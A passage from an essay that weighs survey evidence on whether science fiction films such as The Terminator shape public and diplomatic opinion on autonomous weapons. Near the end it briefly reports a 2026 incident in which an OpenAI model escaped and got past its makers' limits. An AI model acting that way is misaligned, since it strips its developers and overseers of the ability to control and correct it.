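Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested the effect of the films themselves, as they describe in Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans marked which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half did this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they had the films in mind, and half did it afterwards. Across the whole sample, neither the order of the questions nor the "killer robots" label made a significant difference to people's opinions.

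The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction, who were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger still if the film questions came first, but only among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter call this effect "strong" but give no percentages in that account.

A reminder of the films could strongly affect fans without visibly changing opinion in the public as a whole. Suppose that devoted viewers make up a tenth of the population and that the reminder raises their opposition by 20 points. Opposition in the whole population then rises by 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, which a survey of 1,000 people can't detect. The survey would include only about 100 fans, or 50 in each half of the sample, so even a 20-point effect would be barely large enough to detect among them.

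This result calls for caution. Nobody assigned people to watch science fiction, so devoted viewers may oppose the weapons because of their age, their politics or whatever drew them to such films. The question order was random, so the extra opposition among fans who were reminded of the films is better evidence that the films matter. But Carpenter's 2014 article describes the same design and reports no significant difference from either having seen the films or being reminded of them, so the later result apparently comes from reanalyzing the same 1,000 people's answers. Checking more groups makes a chance finding more likely. With five independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

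The experiment also had no participants who were unfamiliar with the Terminator, since such people would be hard to find in the United States. It compared Americans who had just been reminded of these films with Americans who hadn't. If most of them already picture a metal skeleton when they read "autonomous weapon", a list of film titles or the phrase "killer robots" adds nothing. Watching a whole film can have more effect than reading a list of titles. In one psychology experiment, people who watched a feature film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterward than people who watched a different film. That experiment wasn't about weapons, though, and understanding robots more clearly doesn't necessarily make people want to ban them.

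### Asking people what influenced them

Another approach is to ask people directly. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, include a chapter called "From the Reel to the Real" by Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan, who surveyed 510 people in India in January 2023. They asked about four common stories, or narratives, of weaponised AI:

- In "dominance", AI gives its makers smarter weapons for attack and protection.
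- In "uprising", a superintelligence overthrows the people who built it.
- In "alienation", intelligent machines raise doubts about what it means to be human.
- In "gratification", machines become friends, servants and guardians.

Most of the Indian respondents knew all four stories. 395 people recognised dominance, the best known, and 292 recognised gratification, the least known. When Bode and Mohan asked respondents which story had most influenced their thinking, 35% chose dominance, in which the weapons work for their owners, and 25% chose uprising, in which the weapons revolt.

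Many respondents named Indian films instead of American ones, most often *Robot*, its sequel *2.0*, and *Ra.One*. A few mentioned the ancient epic *Mahabharata*. Bode and Mohan presume that they were thinking of divine weapons, such as a discus that finds its target by itself and returns to its owner. That would mean the idea of an autonomous weapon is much older than the computer.

The chapter belongs to a larger project that asked the same questions in four countries. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports whether people thought fiction had influenced their views on regulating such technology, and how they responded when asked to explain.

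| Country | People surveyed | Said fiction had influenced their view of regulation | Answered "I don't know" when asked to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 510 | 57% | 50% |
| United States | 511 | 51% | 42% |
| France | 508 | 39% | 58% |
| Japan | 508 | Under half, since 51% were unsure | 76% |

The third column is weak evidence that fiction has a large influence, because people are often wrong about what shaped their opinions, and these respondents had just answered a string of questions about films. The question also left out the direction of the influence, so people would answer "yes" whether a heroic robot had made them more relaxed about weapons or Skynet had frightened them. In India, a further 15% of the explanations were unusable, including some that respondents had apparently generated with AI. Bode and colleagues rightly draw no firm conclusion about how much fiction affects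 views on regulation.

The open-ended answers were more informative. Many respondents, especially in the United States, worried about bad people using the weapons or about the weapons malfunctioning. Neither fear depends on a machine having plans of its own, and Bode and colleagues suggest that the *Terminator* image "might be less influential than widely assumed".

A comparison with ordinary polling also suggests that knowing stories about robot uprisings isn't enough to turn people against autonomous weapons. The Indian and American respondents were the most familiar with the four stories, yet in a 2020 Ipsos poll, 56% of Indians supported the weapons and 55% of Americans opposed them. The samples and years differ, and the Indian survey was online and in English.

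### Polls that leave the films out

If fiction has little effect, something else must explain why so many people dislike these weapons. In the 2013 survey, most opponents who gave a reason cited a moral principle, such as the need for human judgement or for someone to be accountable for mistakes. Few mentioned science fiction. But one undecided respondent wrote "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life", which shows how hard it is to separate factual concerns from the influence of films.

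Carpenter also noted that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, who presumably know more about weapons than the average viewer. This would be good evidence that knowledge, rather than Hollywood, produces the opposition if the survey included enough of them. But only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about five.

In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published survey experiments suggesting that public opposition to autonomous weapons was less firm than it had seemed. Support among Americans rose when they were told that rivals were developing the weapons or that the weapons would protect American troops. The result also mattered to lawyers, because campaigners cite polls to argue that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that refers to "the dictates of public conscience".

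Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had tested only scenarios that favoured the weapons. She wrote that he would have complained if she had described machines that turned on their masters or slaughtered civilians. She thought the best evidence was what people said without prompting. Horowitz replied there in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that they agreed on a good deal. He accepted that the public opposed the weapons in principle and said he wanted to know how far political framing could change people's views, as it does on other issues.

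Both have a point, because they measured different things. Carpenter's poll describes opinion when the weapons aren't in the news, while Horowitz's experiments are closer to what would happen after a president said on television that China had such weapons and America needed them. Carpenter's poll also involved some prompting. In a comment under her 2013 post, she mentioned that she had "primed respondents to think specifically about future autonomous weapons not drones". That is a reasonable way to keep people on the subject, but it also steers them towards machines that few people have seen outside films.

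A 2023 experiment tested some of the bad outcomes that Carpenter had said were missing. Each of 999 Americans read one of five versions of a story about a UN-backed operation against insurgents. The versions dealt with accidents, legal responsibility and human dignity. Opinions depended heavily on whether people expected the autonomous weapon to make more or fewer errors than one under human control. Concern for dignity had a weaker effect. So people give moral reasons when a pollster asks for them, but expecting more or fewer mistakes can also change their opinions.

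All of this work has an American bias. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment from February 2026, points out that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated approval. The counterinsurgency story partly shares this problem.

These polls suggest that fiction has a minor influence compared with information about errors and military need. Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" changed opinion by less than the survey could detect, whereas describing the risks or the enemy differently changed it clearly. But the polls can't show where people got their first expectations. Someone who assumes that armed robots make mistakes may be thinking of a crashed laptop, a news report or the malfunctioning police robot in *RoboCop*, though probably not *The Terminator*,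 whose machine shoots accurately.

### The argument over the Terminator comparison

Some critics of the "killer robots" framing think it is too effective at scaring people. In 2013 Gregory McNeal accused the campaign in *Forbes* of using scare tactics on a complicated subject, and an NBC News writer asked whether "hysteria over the robopocalypse" could hold back technology that saves lives. Other critics worry that the framing makes the issue easier to dismiss. A reader of Carpenter's blog wrote that such comic-book language would help opponents belittle a serious issue. Carpenter's wording test found little sign of either effect on the public, but it didn't examine whether the phrase could make officials stop listening, as the Geneva speakers who brought up *The Terminator* evidently thought it could.

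A related worry is that the films make real weapons look harmless by comparison. An official can truthfully say that nobody is building Skynet and then approve a drone that selects its own targets. Some answers in the four-country survey fit this worry. One Indian respondent wrote that the "usage of robots in warfare is unheard of still", although India had bought the radar-hunting Harpy drone from Israel years earlier. Some Japanese respondents also placed weaponised AI in the future. These respondents may simply not have known about existing weapons, and films may have had no effect on that. To show that films draw attention away from existing weapons, a researcher would have to find that people who had just watched one paid less attention to a report about those weapons, and nobody seems to have tested this.

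On the other hand, stories let people argue about a weapon before an army has it, when a ban would be easiest. *Weaponized AI Narratives* (2026) treats science fiction as "speculative modelling" and compares the risks in fictional works with the technical features of known weapons. *Slaughterbots*, for example, came out several years before small attack drones became an everyday weapon in Ukraine.

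A famous film is neither necessary for early debate about a weapon nor enough to produce a rule against it. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, without a famous film to build public opposition. There is still no binding treaty on autonomous weapons, although *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has made headlines since 2013.

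The events of 2026 gave both sides new material. ABC11's article about "Skynet Day", the nickname that followed the OpenAI model's escape in July, set out Skynet's fictional timetable, a strange way to explain a computer break-in that involved no weapons. But the article also described Gospel, Israel's real targeting software, which some readers probably learned about only because of the reference to Skynet. They may also have concluded that the escaped model and the targeting software were parts of the same story, although the model got past its makers' limits and the software does what its owners want.

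Payne's nuclear tournament received similar treatment, including the *2001* title and the Skynet joke in Panda and Reddie's commentary. The computer in *2001* refuses a human order, whereas the models in the tournament refused nothing and pursued territory, which the game rewarded. The relevant question is what the machine's users told it to achieve, but a reader who takes the film literally will ask how to keep a machine obedient. Panda and Reddie discuss the real problem at length after the joke, much as Garlasco advised, but more people see a headline than read the article.

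### Diplomats and officials

None of the surveys included diplomats. They may react differently from the public, because they act on instructions from their capitals and many have legal or military advisers. Some delegates are surely devoted science fiction viewers, the one group in which Young and Carpenter found an effect, but nobody has questioned them in a published study.

Public opinion is also a poor predictor of what governments do in these talks. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans and 59% of Japanese opposed autonomous weapons. Yet according to Bode and colleagues, the American government opposes new international law on them, and Japan has moved towards the American position. Even if films had created all of that public opposition, it hasn't decided either country's policy. Public opinion in other countries matters even less when a single state can block a text, as Russia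 showed in November.

The closest study of official behaviour is by Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode, who compared written statements the United States made to the UN talks between 2014 and 2022 with the first two *Terminator* films. They found that the statements presented autonomous weapons as protective, obedient and precise, like the reprogrammed machine in the second film. This cleverly reverses the usual complaint about the films, but a resemblance does not show that the films influenced the statements. The Pentagon was already praising guided bombs for their precision before *Terminator 2* reached cinemas in July 1991.

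Carpenter's observations have a similar limit. She could hear who mentioned a film in the conference room and ask campaigners why they chose a name, but she couldn't see the instructions delegates had from their ministries. To show that a story changed a country's position, a historian would need something like the drafting papers behind Reagan's computer security directive. The *Slaughterbots* screening would be a sensible place to start. Delegations made formal statements in Geneva that week and met again the following April, so a researcher could see which positions changed in between and ask the officials who wrote the new instructions whether they had watched the film.
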